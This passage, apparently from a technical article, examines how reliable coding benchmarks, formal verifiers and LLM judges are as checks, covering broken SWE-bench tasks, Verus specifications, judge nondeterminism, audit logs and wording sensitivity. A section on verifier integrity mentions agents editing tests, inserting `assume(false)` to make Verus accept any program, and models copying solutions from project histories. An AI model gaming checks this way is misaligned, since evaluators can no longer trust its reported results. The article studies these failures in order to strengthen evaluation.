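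These faults also affected what a pass meant. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the problem description does not explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled this parameter from the software's release notes. A pass on that problem is evidence of what was in the model's training data as well as of its skill at repairing software.

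The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI selected because a strong model often failed them. If the other 362 problems had no faults, the share for the whole benchmark would be 16.4%. Selecting problems this way is efficient for finding false fails, but it misses many false passes, since a problem with weak tests tends to look solved.

OpenAI initially recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter marked 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Software agents investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on each, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In a separate review, five engineers checked each of the 286 and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. Neither review covered the 445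 tasks that the filter had passed, so any faults there went uncounted.

This second audit also looked for tests that incomplete repairs could pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. The two reviews differed most on the faults that cause false passes. A test that demands an unmentioned function name is easy to point to, but deciding whether tests cover a request adequately requires knowing everything the request implies.

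A model can pass a broken task. The highest pass rate OpenAI reports on these 731 tasks is 80.3%, or 587 tasks. If the engineers were right that 249 of the tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so at least 105 of the passes were on broken tasks. The tests for those tasks may have been too weak, or the model may have guessed or remembered a requirement that its instructions left out.

OpenAI attributes the problem to where the tests come from. Developers of an open-source project write tests to confirm a particular change, often after discussing it at length, and have no reason to make those tests accept every other valid way of making the change. The tests can therefore serve the project well but still be a poor check on a model that saw only the issue report.

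### Formal verifiers

A formal verifier can cover every permitted input because it reasons about the program instead of running it. Verus, the verifier Wilf and colleagues use for Rust programs, takes a program, a specification and proof annotations. The specification consists of a precondition, which defines the permitted inputs, and a postcondition, which defines what must be true of the output. Verus translates all this into logical formulas that, if true, guarantee that the program meets the specification. It accepts the program if an automatic solver proves every formula.

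Wilf and colleagues print a specification for the largest-element problem. The precondition is that the list a has at least one element. The postcondition has two clauses:

a[i] ≤ max for every position i,

a[i] = max for some position i.

On [−4, −2, −9], the faulty function returns 0, which is not in the list. This violates the second clause, so Verus cannot accept the function. A correct version starts with the first element instead of 0. Its annotations state that, at every step of the loop, `max` is at least as large as all the elements examined so far and equal to one of them. This is true at the start, when the program has examined only the first element, and each step keeps it true. When the loop ends, the program has examined the whole list, so the statement is then the postcondition.

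A pass covers every permitted input, but Wilf and colleagues add that this guarantee depends on the trusted computing base, the software that everyone has to trust, such as the verifier itself. A pass also does not establish whether the specification expresses what its author wanted. If the author forgets the second clause, Verus would be right to accept the faulty function, because its result is never smaller than any element and so meets the specification. For the same reason, Verus would be right to accept a function that ignores the list and always returns the largest number the computer can store.

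Verus rejects some correct programs because no general-purpose analysis of programs in an ordinary programming language can be both sound and complete. Wilf and colleagues explain that this limit follows from a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Without its annotations, the correct function would behave exactly as before, but Verus might fail to find a proof and reject it. A rejection therefore shows that the solver didn't find a proof, not that the program is wrong.

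Proof checkers for mathematics, such as Lean, work similarly, with a theorem in place of the specification. The checker confirms that each step of a proof follows from fixed rules. A pass establishes the theorem as written in the checker's formal language, which may differ from the theorem a mathematician had in mind.

### Empty and incomplete specifications

Some specifications are so weak that every program meets them. A precondition might require a list to have more than five elements and fewer than three. No list qualifies, so no input can show that the program is wrong, and a verifier can accept any program. The same happens if the postcondition is always true, for example "the result is positive or it is not". In both cases the proof is valid but gives no evidence that the program works as intended.

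This matters more when a language model writes the specification as well as the program. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,081 files that Verus had accepted, each with a program, a model-written specification and a proof. It tested for empty specifications by using Verus to try to prove that the precondition is never true or that the postcondition always is. At least one of these proofs succeeded for 104 files (1.5%).

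Incomplete specifications were much more common. Wang and colleagues also tested each specification on sample inputs and outputs and compared it with a reference specification. Only 42.3% of the accepted files passed all three checks, and at least one check flagged a problem in 53.5%. However, more than half of the flagged files may have nothing wrong with them, because the only evidence against them is that Verus failed to prove that their specification agreed with the reference, and Verus can fail to prove true statements. About 24% of all accepted files have stronger evidence against them, either a counterexample or a proof that the specification is empty.

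Wang and colleagues apply "soundness" and "completeness" to specifications rather than checks. They call a specification sound if every input-output pair it allows is also allowed by the reference, and complete if it allows every pair that the reference does. In one of their examples, a function should return a shortest list from a collection of lists. The model's specification requires the result to have the minimum length but not to come from the collection. Given [1, 2] and [3], it would allow [9]. The specification is complete but unsound in their sense, while Verus remains sound as a check of programs against it.

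The reference specifications had faults too. Wang and colleagues selected 61 of their 762 references for review because of warning signs. After an expert settled every label, 36 counted as probable defects. Twenty lacked a guarantee they should have contained, and six were empty. Because the selection was deliberate, these numbers don't give a defect rate for all 762, but they show that when a specification differs from its reference, the error may be in the reference.

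### Why determinism does not make a check correct

A deterministic check can repeat the same mistake on every run, as the three tests of `largest` would. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers manage reinforcement learning runs, lists three other conditions that a programmatic check has to meet.

Execution reliability means that the check ran as its author intended. A test can fail because a package is missing, a service is down or a time limit has expired, and such a failure provides no evidence about the program under test. Some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail because of the operating system or Python version. The survey recommends separating a valid negative verdict from an unsuccessful attempt to reach one. The software should therefore report "no verdict" when a check crashes, and developers should not count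 the crash as a fail.

Specification adequacy means that the conditions for a pass capture the task. The suite without negative numbers, the pylint test and the specification without its second clause all fail this requirement, although each can run perfectly. The survey describes looking for such gaps by changing a task into a logically equivalent one and checking whether the model's solution still works. It should if it is a general rule, but probably won't if it is a list of memorised cases.

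Verifier integrity means that the producer cannot interfere with the check or obtain its answers in a way the author didn't intend. An agent that can edit files might edit the tests. Verus has a similar weakness. A file can contain the line `assume(false)`, which makes the verifier treat a false statement as true, so that any postcondition follows. Wilf and colleagues use the line legitimately, to check that a specification is well formed before anyone has written a program for it. If a developer allowed models to put it in their solutions, any program could pass. SWE-Bench Pro had an integrity problem as well as faulty tests. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

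A deterministic check can still fail any of these conditions. The failures also need different remedies, since improving the specification won't fix tests that crash and locking the test file won't strengthen tests that are too weak.

### Finding, showing and repairing a fault

Determinism makes a test suite's faults easier to demonstrate and correct. To show that the suite for `largest` is inadequate, someone only has to send the developer the function and the list [−4, −2, −9]. The developer can run the function and see that it returns 0, without having to trust the person who reported the fault. The developer can then add the missing test and rerun the suite on every stored program to find earlier false passes of this kind.

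Wang and colleagues repaired one of their reference specifications in this way, for a function that returns the smallest element of an array. The reference had lost the requirement that the result be an element of the array, apparently when someone translated it from another language. Eleven accepted files from five models included the requirement, so none matched the reference. Wang and colleagues restored the clause and added the annotations needed to prove it, and Verus accepted the repaired reference with the program unchanged. Verus then proved ten of the eleven specifications equivalent to the new reference. The eleventh failed only because the comparison did not assume that the array was non-empty.

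People outside the organisation that wrote a check can find its faults too, if they have the code and the items. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor reports auditing the whole benchmark and finding that between 15% and 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. This is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but the two aren't directly comparable because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests were too weak. The contributor reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers, who alone can correct the official version, and received no reply.

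Finding faults can also take a long time. The developers of SWE-bench Verified had three experts review every problem before publication, and OpenAI published its audit about 18 months later, after the benchmark had become a standard measure of progress. OpenAI then stopped reporting scores on it instead of repairing the tests. An executed check is a fixed procedure whose faults people can find, show to others and repair, but its verdicts are reliable only to the extent that someone has done that work.

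## How a judge produces a verdict, and whether others can repeat it

Anyone who doubts a test suite's verdict can run the suite again and see which test fails. Rerunning an LLM judge is less conclusive because the second verdict may differ from the first. An outsider then often can't tell whether the difference is due to chance, a changed model or a false report.

### From prompt to verdict

Suppose a teacher asks a judge whether "0.13" is the correct value of 1 divided by 8, to two decimal places. Software first assembles the prompt by inserting the question and answer into a template that contains the instruction, then adding the markers used between messages in the model's training. Details at this stage can affect the verdict. If the item is too long, the software may cut off its end. Some templates insert the current date, so the judge can receive a different prompt tomorrow. Rewording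 the instruction can also change the verdict, even if the meaning stays the same.

The model reads the prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score called a logit for every token that could come next. The software converts the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

The temperature T controls how much of the probability goes to the token with the highest logit. Suppose "yes" has a logit of 2, "no" has a logit of 1, and no other token has a realistic chance. The probability of "yes" is 73% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. When the software draws at random at T = 1, two runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.73 × 0.27, or about 39%. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so at that setting the software always takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

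Many judges write out their reasoning before the verdict. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one different word near the start can lead to a different argument. Suppose a judge has three possible openings. It starts from the exact value, 0.125, with probability 40% and ends by rejecting the answer. It starts from each of two statements about rounding with probability 30% and ends by accepting the answer. With sampling, the judge therefore accepts the answer in 60% of runs. With greedy decoding (temperature zero), it always takes the most likely opening and rejects the answer. Temperature zero makes a verdict more repeatable, but it doesn't necessarily select the verdict the judge gives most often when sampling.

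Finally, a parser, usually a few lines of code, extracts a label from the reply. A parser that searches for the word "correct" will also find it in "not correct". Some replies contain no verdict because they reach a length limit or the model declines to discuss the item, for example if it concerns weapons. The developer must choose how to count these replies. If a judge passes 80 of 100 items, fails 10 and returns no label for 10, the pass rate is 80% if missing labels count as fails, 89% if they are left out and 90% if they count as passes. Asking again until a label appears hides the problem. As with a test that crashes, it is safer to record "no verdict" and report how often it happened.

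### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same reply

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but the logits can still differ between runs. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. Running a language model takes enormous numbers of such additions, often on numbers stored with two or three significant digits.

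The order can change from one run to the next because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes with demand. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that kernels, the programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU), can be deterministic when they receive input of the same shape. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that calls variation in batch size the primary reason nearly all LLM services are nondeterministic. This variation also affects servers without GPUs.

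A judge's verdict can depend on how many other people are using the server, because the batch can change the arithmetic for a single request. *Detent* (2026) traces several ways this can happen. The software may choose a different kernel for a larger batch, or divide the same sum into different blocks. When several GPUs share the work, the amount of data in the batch can determine how they combine their results. The server may also reuse stored calculations from an earlier prompt with the same beginning, which changes how it divides the remaining work.

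Most of these differences don't affect the reply. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) explains that they change it only when the two highest logits are nearly equal, but that the texts can diverge completely after that. A change is more likely in longer reasoning. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, a one-token verdict will almost always be the same, but 1,000 tokens of reasoning will contain at least one change in about 9.5% of runs.

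Accuracy measurements in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) fit this account. The test was AIME'24, a set of 30 competition math problems. On four GPUs with BF16, a common low-precision number format, the accuracy of a Llama model trained to reason at length had a standard deviation of 8.4 percentage points, or about two and a half problems. For an ordinary Llama model of the same size, it was 1.9 points. With FP16, which keeps more digits, the standard deviation fell to zero for the ordinary model but only to 6.9 points for the reasoning model. These models were answering questions rather than judging answers, but a judge that reasons at length is exposed to the same effect.

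Different types of GPU can also produce different results, although hardware is easily blamed by mistake. In tests on three NVIDIA architectures, *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) found differences of up to 37.6% in how often prompts diverged between GPUs. These differences were an artifact of running the tests over two calendar days, without which there would have been no divergence. A date in the prompt, for example, could cause such an effect.

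A provider can also update a model, or run it with less precise arithmetic, without changing the name that customers use. A check repeated after such a change uses a different judge, and no temperature setting can correct for that. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) lists an unnoticed mix of model versions among the hazards of safety-analysis tools that use LLMs. Dated model versions reduce this risk if the provider offers them and keeps them unchanged.

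### What it costs to remove the effect of the batch

Inference is batch-invariant if a request gets the same output whatever other requests the server processes with it. *CoRun* (2026) notes that this is a stronger property than giving the same result whenever the same batch is repeated. Thinking Machines Lab achieved it in 2025 with kernels that always add numbers in the same order, but these kernels lack optimisations that make servers fast. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a server handling eleven requests, only one of which needed deterministic output. The whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56% to about 415 tokens per second.

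Other 2026 methods keep the fast kernels and control the shape of their input. *CoRun* pads incomplete batches so that the model always receives the same shape. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch shape, and reports that this adds 5.4–6.9% to the response time of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. vLLM's own batch-invariant mode more than doubled the response time. These tests used two models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and batches of four, so the slowdown could be different on a busy commercial server.

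Batch invariance adds an overhead of around 6%, so a team that runs its own judge has little reason to accept verdicts that depend on server load. Customers of a commercial service usually can't change how it batches requests. Even with batch invariance, the same output is guaranteed only while the model, software and hardware stay the same.

### How often verdicts flip

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how repeatable LLM judges' verdicts are. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o each answered 29 tasks once, in ten categories including writing, coding, mathematics and ethics. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, acted as judges. Each judge compared each pair of answers 50 times at temperature 1 and returned "A", "B" or "tie". It also scored each answer separately 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10.

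For N comparisons of the same pair, Yagubyan defines the flip rate as the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one:

flip rate = 1 − max(n_A, n_B, n_tie) / N.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean flip rate, temperature 1 | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate | 4% | 6% |
| Highest flip rate | 46% | 56% |
| Questions above 20% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Questions with no flips | 11 of 29 | 14 of 29 |
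| Mean flip rate, temperature 0 | 2.8% | 7.9% |

(The counts of questions with no flips come from the paper's question-by-question results. Its summary gives 8 and 10.)

The overall mean flip rate is 13.6%, but few questions were close to it. Many received the same verdict every or nearly every time, while 28% had flip rates above 20%. The highest rate was 56%, which is possible because there are three labels, and the most common verdict on that question, "tie", came up in only 44% of runs.

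Yagubyan says that roughly one in seven verdicts would change on a second run. This is an underestimate, because the flip rate compares each run with the most common verdict rather than with another run. If a share f of the runs differ from the most common verdict, two independent runs disagree with probability at least 2f(1 − f). Averaged over the 29 questions, this lower bound is about 18% for each judge.

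The study's design probably raised these rates. Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched answers, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 in the separate scoring. A single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points, far more than the gap between the two answers in most pairs, so the judges often had no clear reason to prefer either one. A pair with one obviously wrong answer would probably produce fewer flips. The software also randomised the order of the two answers on each run, so some flips may be due to order rather than chance.

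The same uncertainty affects the results at temperature zero, which come from ten comparisons per question. GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts still varied on 7 of the 29 questions, and on one they split evenly. Yagubyan attributes this to batching and rounding at the provider, but if the order of the answers also varied, the experiment can't separate the two causes.

Yagubyan also calculated how many runs a stable majority vote would need. A single run agreed with the majority of all 50 in 86.6% of cases. Three runs raised this to about 90%, and eleven to 95%. These are averages, and some questions need far more. If a judge returns one of two labels and its runs are independent, the probability that K votes (with K odd) give the minority verdict is

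Σ_{j > K/2} C(K, j) f^j (1 − f)^(K − j),

where C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of K. For eleven votes, this is 1.2% when f = 0.20 but 39% when f = 0.46. In the second case, even 51 votes would give the minority verdict about 28% of the time. Reporting such a pair as undecided would be more informative than paying for more votes.

The benchmark for all these figures is the judge's own majority verdict over 50 runs. Yagubyan calls departures from it "incorrect", but the study has no independent record of which answer was better. A majority vote also can't correct an error the judge makes consistently. The two judges' majorities agreed on only 22 of the 29 questions.

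Both models are also small, old and from the same provider. With only 29 questions, the 95% confidence interval for each judge's mean flip rate runs from about 8% to 20%. The paper doesn't say how refusals or replies without a label were counted. The study shows that a single verdict on a closely matched pair can be unreliable, but its 13.6% flip rate shouldn't be used as a general error rate for LLM judges.

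### Stable verdicts with unstable reasons

In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) obtained nearly constant verdicts under different conditions. Four models wrote employee performance reviews and career statements from 80 invented profiles. The same four models then judged all 320 texts at temperature zero, answering yes-or-no questions such as "Is the word count ≤ 200?" and justifying each answer in writing. Each judge assessed each text 90 times.

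Average agreement between runs was at least 99.3% for both kinds of text, on both objective and subjective questions. To measure whether the justifications also agreed, Shergadwala used software to extract the main evidence from each one, such as a number or a quotation, and group matching evidence. The score for a question was the share of runs in the largest group. It was above 90% for most questions about specific content, such as whether a review mentioned at least two projects, but only 19% and 30% for the word limits.

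A judge can give inconsistent word counts and still return the same verdict. If the limit is 200 words and the judge counts 185 on one run and 192 on the next, at least one count is wrong, but the text passes both times. The verdict would change only if an error moved the count across the limit, as might happen with a text of 199 words. A few lines of code would count the words correctly every time.

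For subjective questions, unstable reasons are weaker evidence of a fault. The score was 35% on whether a career statement felt action-oriented, but two runs could cite different verbs in the same statement and both be right. Shergadwala suggests that judges may invent evidence to support a "yes" they would have given anyway. The low scores are consistent with this, but the study didn't compare the verdicts with correct answers, so it can't show how often this happened.

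High agreement can also mean that a question was easy, or that the judge nearly always gives the same answer. A judge that accepted every text would always agree with itself, but it would be useless as a check. On one question about headlines, the judges agreed with themselves 99.8% of the time, but a statistic that corrects for chance agreement was only 0.52, where 1 is perfect. Such a gap arises when almost all verdicts are the same.

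The two studies don't contradict each other. Yagubyan asked judges to choose between answers of nearly equal quality, mostly at temperature 1, while Shergadwala asked yes-or-no questions at temperature zero. A judge that gives "yes" a 99% probability will rarely change its verdict, even with sampling. When the probabilities are close to even, small rounding differences can change the verdict even at temperature zero.

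### What a hash log can show

A developer who publishes a judge's verdicts may be asked to show that the named model gave them in response to the named prompt. The simplest evidence is a log. For each run, Tetteh and colleagues' tool records the model's name, the temperature, the random seed and the software versions. For each call to the model, it records the time and a hash of the prompt and the reply. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text. The tool uses SHA-256, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. If the developer later discloses the prompt, an outsider can hash it and check that it matches the log.

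A hash doesn't always keep a text secret. If the verdict is "yes" or "no", anyone can hash both words and see which result is in the log. To prevent this, the developer can attach a long random string to the verdict before hashing and disclose the string only during an audit.

A log that its owner can rewrite is weak evidence. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, describes a stronger version for AI agents, in which sender and receiver both sign each record, and each record contains the hash of the previous one. Changing an old record would break every later link. Adding a record took only 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop-class processor, and checking 100,000 took 3.5 seconds.

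The signature shows only who sent a reply, not which model produced it. A provider could run a cheaper model and sign its output under the expensive model's name, and every check of the log would pass. A log can also omit runs. If a judge accepts a particular answer in 20% of runs, someone who tries eleven times has a 91% chance of at least one pass and could publish only that one. To rule this out, the developer has to commit to the random seed and the number of runs in advance, and the log has to include every run.

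### Running the judge again

An outsider with access to the same model can resend the logged prompt and compare the new reply with the logged one. Requiring identical replies is too strict if the service is nondeterministic, so Zhou accepts a replay when the two texts are similar enough. One of the similarity measures, CharMatch, counts the positions at which both texts have the same character and divides by the length of the longer text.

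Zhou tested nine models from seven providers at temperature zero. The mean CharMatch between repeated replies from the same model ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5, compared with 0.114 between replies from different models. Requests went through OpenRouter, which can send them to different hosts, and this may have contributed to the variation for models that several companies run.

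The measure also exaggerates some differences. "The answer is correct" and "An answer is correct" match at only one of 21 character positions, because the shorter first word shifts everything after it. Zhou therefore also tried other measures, including how much the sets of words in the two texts overlap.

At CharMatch's best threshold, 0.146, the failure rate for genuine replays and the pass rate for other models added up to 43%. For word overlap, the total was 41%. Both totals are too high for a decision about a single reply.

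More replays can give stronger evidence. If a substitute model would fail the comparison on a share p of prompts, it passes n independent comparisons with probability (1 − p)^n. After 100 passes out of 100, the auditor can therefore be 99% confident that p is at most 4.5%, provided the prompts are a random sample of normal use. But a genuine model that passes each comparison with probability 0.9 would almost never pass all 100, so the auditor has to allow some failures, which weakens the bound.

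Comparing only the verdicts would avoid the problem of different wording, but a match would be poor evidence of honesty because many models would give the same "yes". A mismatch would also be poor evidence of dishonesty because, on the pairs in Yagubyan's study, an honest provider's second run would contradict its first about 18% of the time at temperature 1.

### Proof of computation

Cryptographers have methods for proving that a particular computation produced a particular result. In principle, a provider could use them to prove that a judge's reply came from a specified model without revealing the model's parameters. Zhou cites about 120 seconds to produce such a proof for a 7-billion-parameter model and about 10 milliseconds to check it. Existing proof systems typically need integer arithmetic, which is inefficient on modern GPUs, according to Guo and colleagues.

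In *IMMACULATE*, Guo and colleagues reduce the computation needed for proofs by proving only a random sample of replies. The provider first publishes a hash that commits it to a full-precision version of its model. With every reply, it commits to the logits for the tokens it chose. An auditor sends requests that look like an ordinary user's, then reveals its identity and asks for proofs.

For each proof, the provider runs the full-precision model and forces it to follow the original reply's tokens, so that one different token doesn't make the rest of the comparison meaningless. The proof then includes the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the original and full-precision probabilities at each step. Ordinary rounding rarely produces large distances. For LLaMA3-70B in BF16, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps. This rose to 1.7% when the provider used the less precise FP8 format,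 and to 11% when it substituted a smaller model.

The method flags a reply if too many of its steps have large gaps. It caught 42% to 99% of replies from substituted models, depending on the model and the questions, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of replies computed in FP8. It flagged no honest replies in the test. Guo and colleagues use a statistical model of rare events to estimate that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000, but a test on a few thousand replies can't confirm that directly.

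These detection rates are enough to audit a provider over time. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the method catches 1% of those, each audited request exposes it with probability 0.001. About 3,000 audits then give a 95% chance of at least one detection:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^3000 ≈ 0.95.

Committing to the logits reduced throughput by at most 1%. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original reply, but a large provider would have to prove only a tiny share of its requests. The prototype runs the proof inside a protected area of a processor, so the auditor has to trust the hardware. Guo and colleagues note that purely cryptographic proofs would avoid this but add much more overhead.

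The method is less suited to a dispute over one verdict. Guo and colleagues assume that the provider cheats to save money, does so on at least 10% of requests, and can't recognise the auditor. A provider that altered a single verdict for a favoured customer would not fit these assumptions.

| Method | What an outsider can confirm | Reported cost | Errors and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed hash log (Zhou) | Nobody has changed the recorded prompt and reply | 0.45 ms per record | Does not show which model produced the reply |
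| Replay (Zhou) | The reply resembles those of the named model | At least one more run | Two error rates add up to 41–43% for one comparison |
| *IMMACULATE* (Guo and colleagues) | The provider usually runs the claimed model | Up to 1% of throughput, plus 400–900 times the normal running time for each audited reply | Misses 1–58% of substituted replies and about 90–99% of FP8 replies; false alarms estimated below 1 in 100,000 |
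| Proof of the full computation (as cited by Zhou) | This reply came from the specified model | About 120 s for a 7-billion-parameter model | Negligible error if the cryptographic assumptions hold |

Guo and colleagues use "soundness" and "completeness" in their audits to describe claims about how the provider ran the model, not whether a verdict is right. If a judge rejects "0.13" because one eighth is exactly 0.125, a perfect proof would confirm that the specified model rejected it, but the verdict would still be a false fail under the usual rounding rule. Similarly, an inadequate test suite can give a wrong verdict even when a proof confirms that it ran as written.

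## How wording and order change a judge's verdict

A proof that a particular model gave a verdict covers only the prompt that was used. If the teacher had asked "Is this accurate?" instead of "Is this correct?", the same model might have accepted "0.13", and a second proof would have confirmed that verdict too. The two questions mean the same thing and concern the same answer, so a check of the form accept(x, y) would give the same verdict for both.

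### The invariance principle

If a verdict should depend only on the item and the requirement, a change that alters neither should not change the verdict. Let J(x, y, w, o) be a judge's verdict, where x is the requirement, y is the item (or a pair of candidates), w is the wording of the instruction and o is the order of the candidates. Invariance means J stays the same for every order and every wording with the same meaning. If the judge samples its verdicts at random, the probability of each verdict should stay the same.

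Order is easier to test than wording. Swapping two candidates changes neither text, but it takes judgement to decide whether a reworded instruction still means the same thing. Most people would treat "Is this statement accurate?" and "Is this statement factually correct?" as the same question. "Which response is better?" and "Which response is of higher quality?" are less clearly equivalent, because a quick, rough answer may be better for someone in a hurry even if its quality is lower. A judge that answers those two questions differently may be answering each one correctly.

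### Separating wording from noise

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judges on 880 items that people had already labelled. The items belong to four tasks:

- deciding whether a statement is factually correct (250 items)
- rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5 (250)
- choosing the passage more relevant to a query (250)
- choosing the better of two responses (130)

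Each task has five instructions meant to be equivalent, and each item comes with two of them, A and B. The judge receives the item twice with A, then twice with B. In the two tasks where the judge chooses between a pair of options, it also receives every pair in both orders.

The Judge Sensitivity Score (JSS) is the share of items on which two verdicts agree. Bellibatlu and colleagues calculate it once for the two wordings and once for the repeats, and subtract:

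ΔJSS = JSS_para − JSS_rep.

A negative result means that rewording the instruction changes more verdicts than repeating it does.

Two judges can repeat their ratings about equally often across wordings even when wording affects one far more than the other. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same coherence rating under both wordings for 66.8% of summaries, and one version of DeepSeek V4 Flash did so for 62.8%. When the instruction was identical, Llama repeated its rating every time, but DeepSeek did so only 63.0% of the time. Subtracting each judge's rate across wordings from its rate under identical instructions gives a measured wording effect of 33.2 percentage points for Llama and 0.2 points for DeepSeek.

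DeepSeek's result doesn't show that its ratings are insensitive to wording. Suppose a judge gives label k with probability p_k under one wording and q_k under the other. Two verdicts under different wordings agree with probability Σ p_k q_k, while repeats agree with an average probability of ½(Σ p_k² + Σ q_k²). The expected difference is

ΔJSS = −½ Σ (p_k − q_k)².

A judge that always returns "yes" under one wording and "no" under the other scores −1. A judge that returns "yes" 60% of the time under one and 40% under the other scores −0.04, although its more common verdict has also reversed. Because random variation hides sensitivity to wording in this way, Bellibatlu and colleagues interpret a result only if repeats agreed at least 90% of the time, which leaves 87 of their 98 combinations of judge and task.

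The same masking appeared when Claude Haiku 4.5 ran inside an agent program that sent it items in batches of fifty. On coherence, agreement between repeats of the same wording fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and agreement between different wordings fell from 79.2% to 56.0%. The measured effect of wording is the difference between these two rates, so it shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points. A developer who looked only at that difference would have wrongly concluded that the judge had become more stable.

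### How much rewording changes

Under the formula, ΔJSS can't be positive on average, so a pooled result below zero is unsurprising, but its size matters. Bellibatlu and colleagues treated two percentage points as the smallest loss that matters in practice, a threshold they chose after seeing the first judge's results.

| Task | Mean change in agreement (points) | 95% interval, judges grouped by vendor | 95% interval, items grouped by source | Loss above two points? |
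|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | −18.1 | −24.8 to −11.4 | −19.1 to −16.7 | Yes |
| Factuality | −5.7 | −8.5 to −2.9 | −6.7 to −4.9 | Yes |
| Preference | −4.5 | −7.4 to −1.6 | −6.6 to −4.0 | Not established |
| Relevance | −3.4 | −5.8 to −1.0 | −4.6 to −3.0 | Not established |

(The vendor intervals follow from the published standard errors. The published intervals by source belong to slightly different means, such as −5.2 for preference.)

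The vendor intervals are wider because judges from the same vendor are not independent. Seven of the 25 judges come from Alibaba, and models from one company often share training data and methods, so a shared sensitivity could count seven times. If each judge counts separately, all four tasks exceed the two-point threshold. When the analysis groups judges by vendor and corrects for testing four tasks, that claim fails for relevance and, narrowly, for preference. The intervals by source help predict how these judges would do on similar items, but the vendor intervals are a better guide for a judge from another vendor.

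Coherence is the least stable task, largely because it uses a five-point scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. Most of the changed ratings had moved by one point. The answer to a yes-or-no question can also stay the same when the underlying probabilities change. If rewording lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 55%, a judge at temperature zero still outputs "yes", whereas a similar shift on a five-point scale could turn a 4 into a 3. The small losses on two-way choices may therefore be partly due to less sensitive measurement.

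Among the interpretable coherence results, the loss also varied by judge, from 6.2 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 33.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. Larger models were not reliably more stable. On relevance, Qwen3 lost 3.6 points with 32 billion parameters but 0.4 with 14 billion. The sample includes no OpenAI models, and all the prompts are in English.

All these figures depend on the paired instructions being equivalent, which nobody outside the project has confirmed. An automatic audit checked that both instructions in a pair ask for the same labels and that neither reverses the question, but it can't compare meanings. Checking equivalence is manageable, since there are only 40 pairs and the paper prints all the wordings. The assumption looks safe for coherence, where every instruction asks for a rating from 1 (incoherent) to 5 (very coherent). It is more doubtful for preference, where some instructions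 ask for the "better" response, some for the "stronger" one and some for the one "of higher quality".

### Why the first version was withdrawn

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of *JudgeSense* after reviewers found serious faults. Its 75 items were written directly into the program, although the paper said they came from existing benchmarks. In every pair, the correct candidate came first, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfectly accurate and stable.

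A third fault was that "yes" meant a response contained errors under one factuality instruction, but meant it was right under the others. A judge that answered correctly under both wordings therefore counted as inconsistent. Every judge had nearly the same rate of apparent flips, which suggested that the instruction was at fault rather than the models.

In the first version of their paper, Bellibatlu and colleagues also concluded that the task affects stability more than the choice of judge does. They had tested three judges, all from Anthropic, which behaved alike. They withdrew the claim after testing judges from eight vendors and finding that the task and the choice of judge affect stability about equally.

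Their rebuilt benchmark had new faults before release. For example, the software assigned instruction pairs in step with an alternating sequence of true and false statements, so the wording alone revealed the answer. They found this by asking how well a program with no understanding of the text could score. Anyone measuring a judge's sensitivity can take the same precaution, because a fault in the test items can look like a fault in the judge.

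### Does rigid scoring create the sensitivity?

According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of language models' reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid answer matching and from scoring methods based on the probabilities of fixed answers. The paper found that results vary less across prompts when a language model judges the answers instead.

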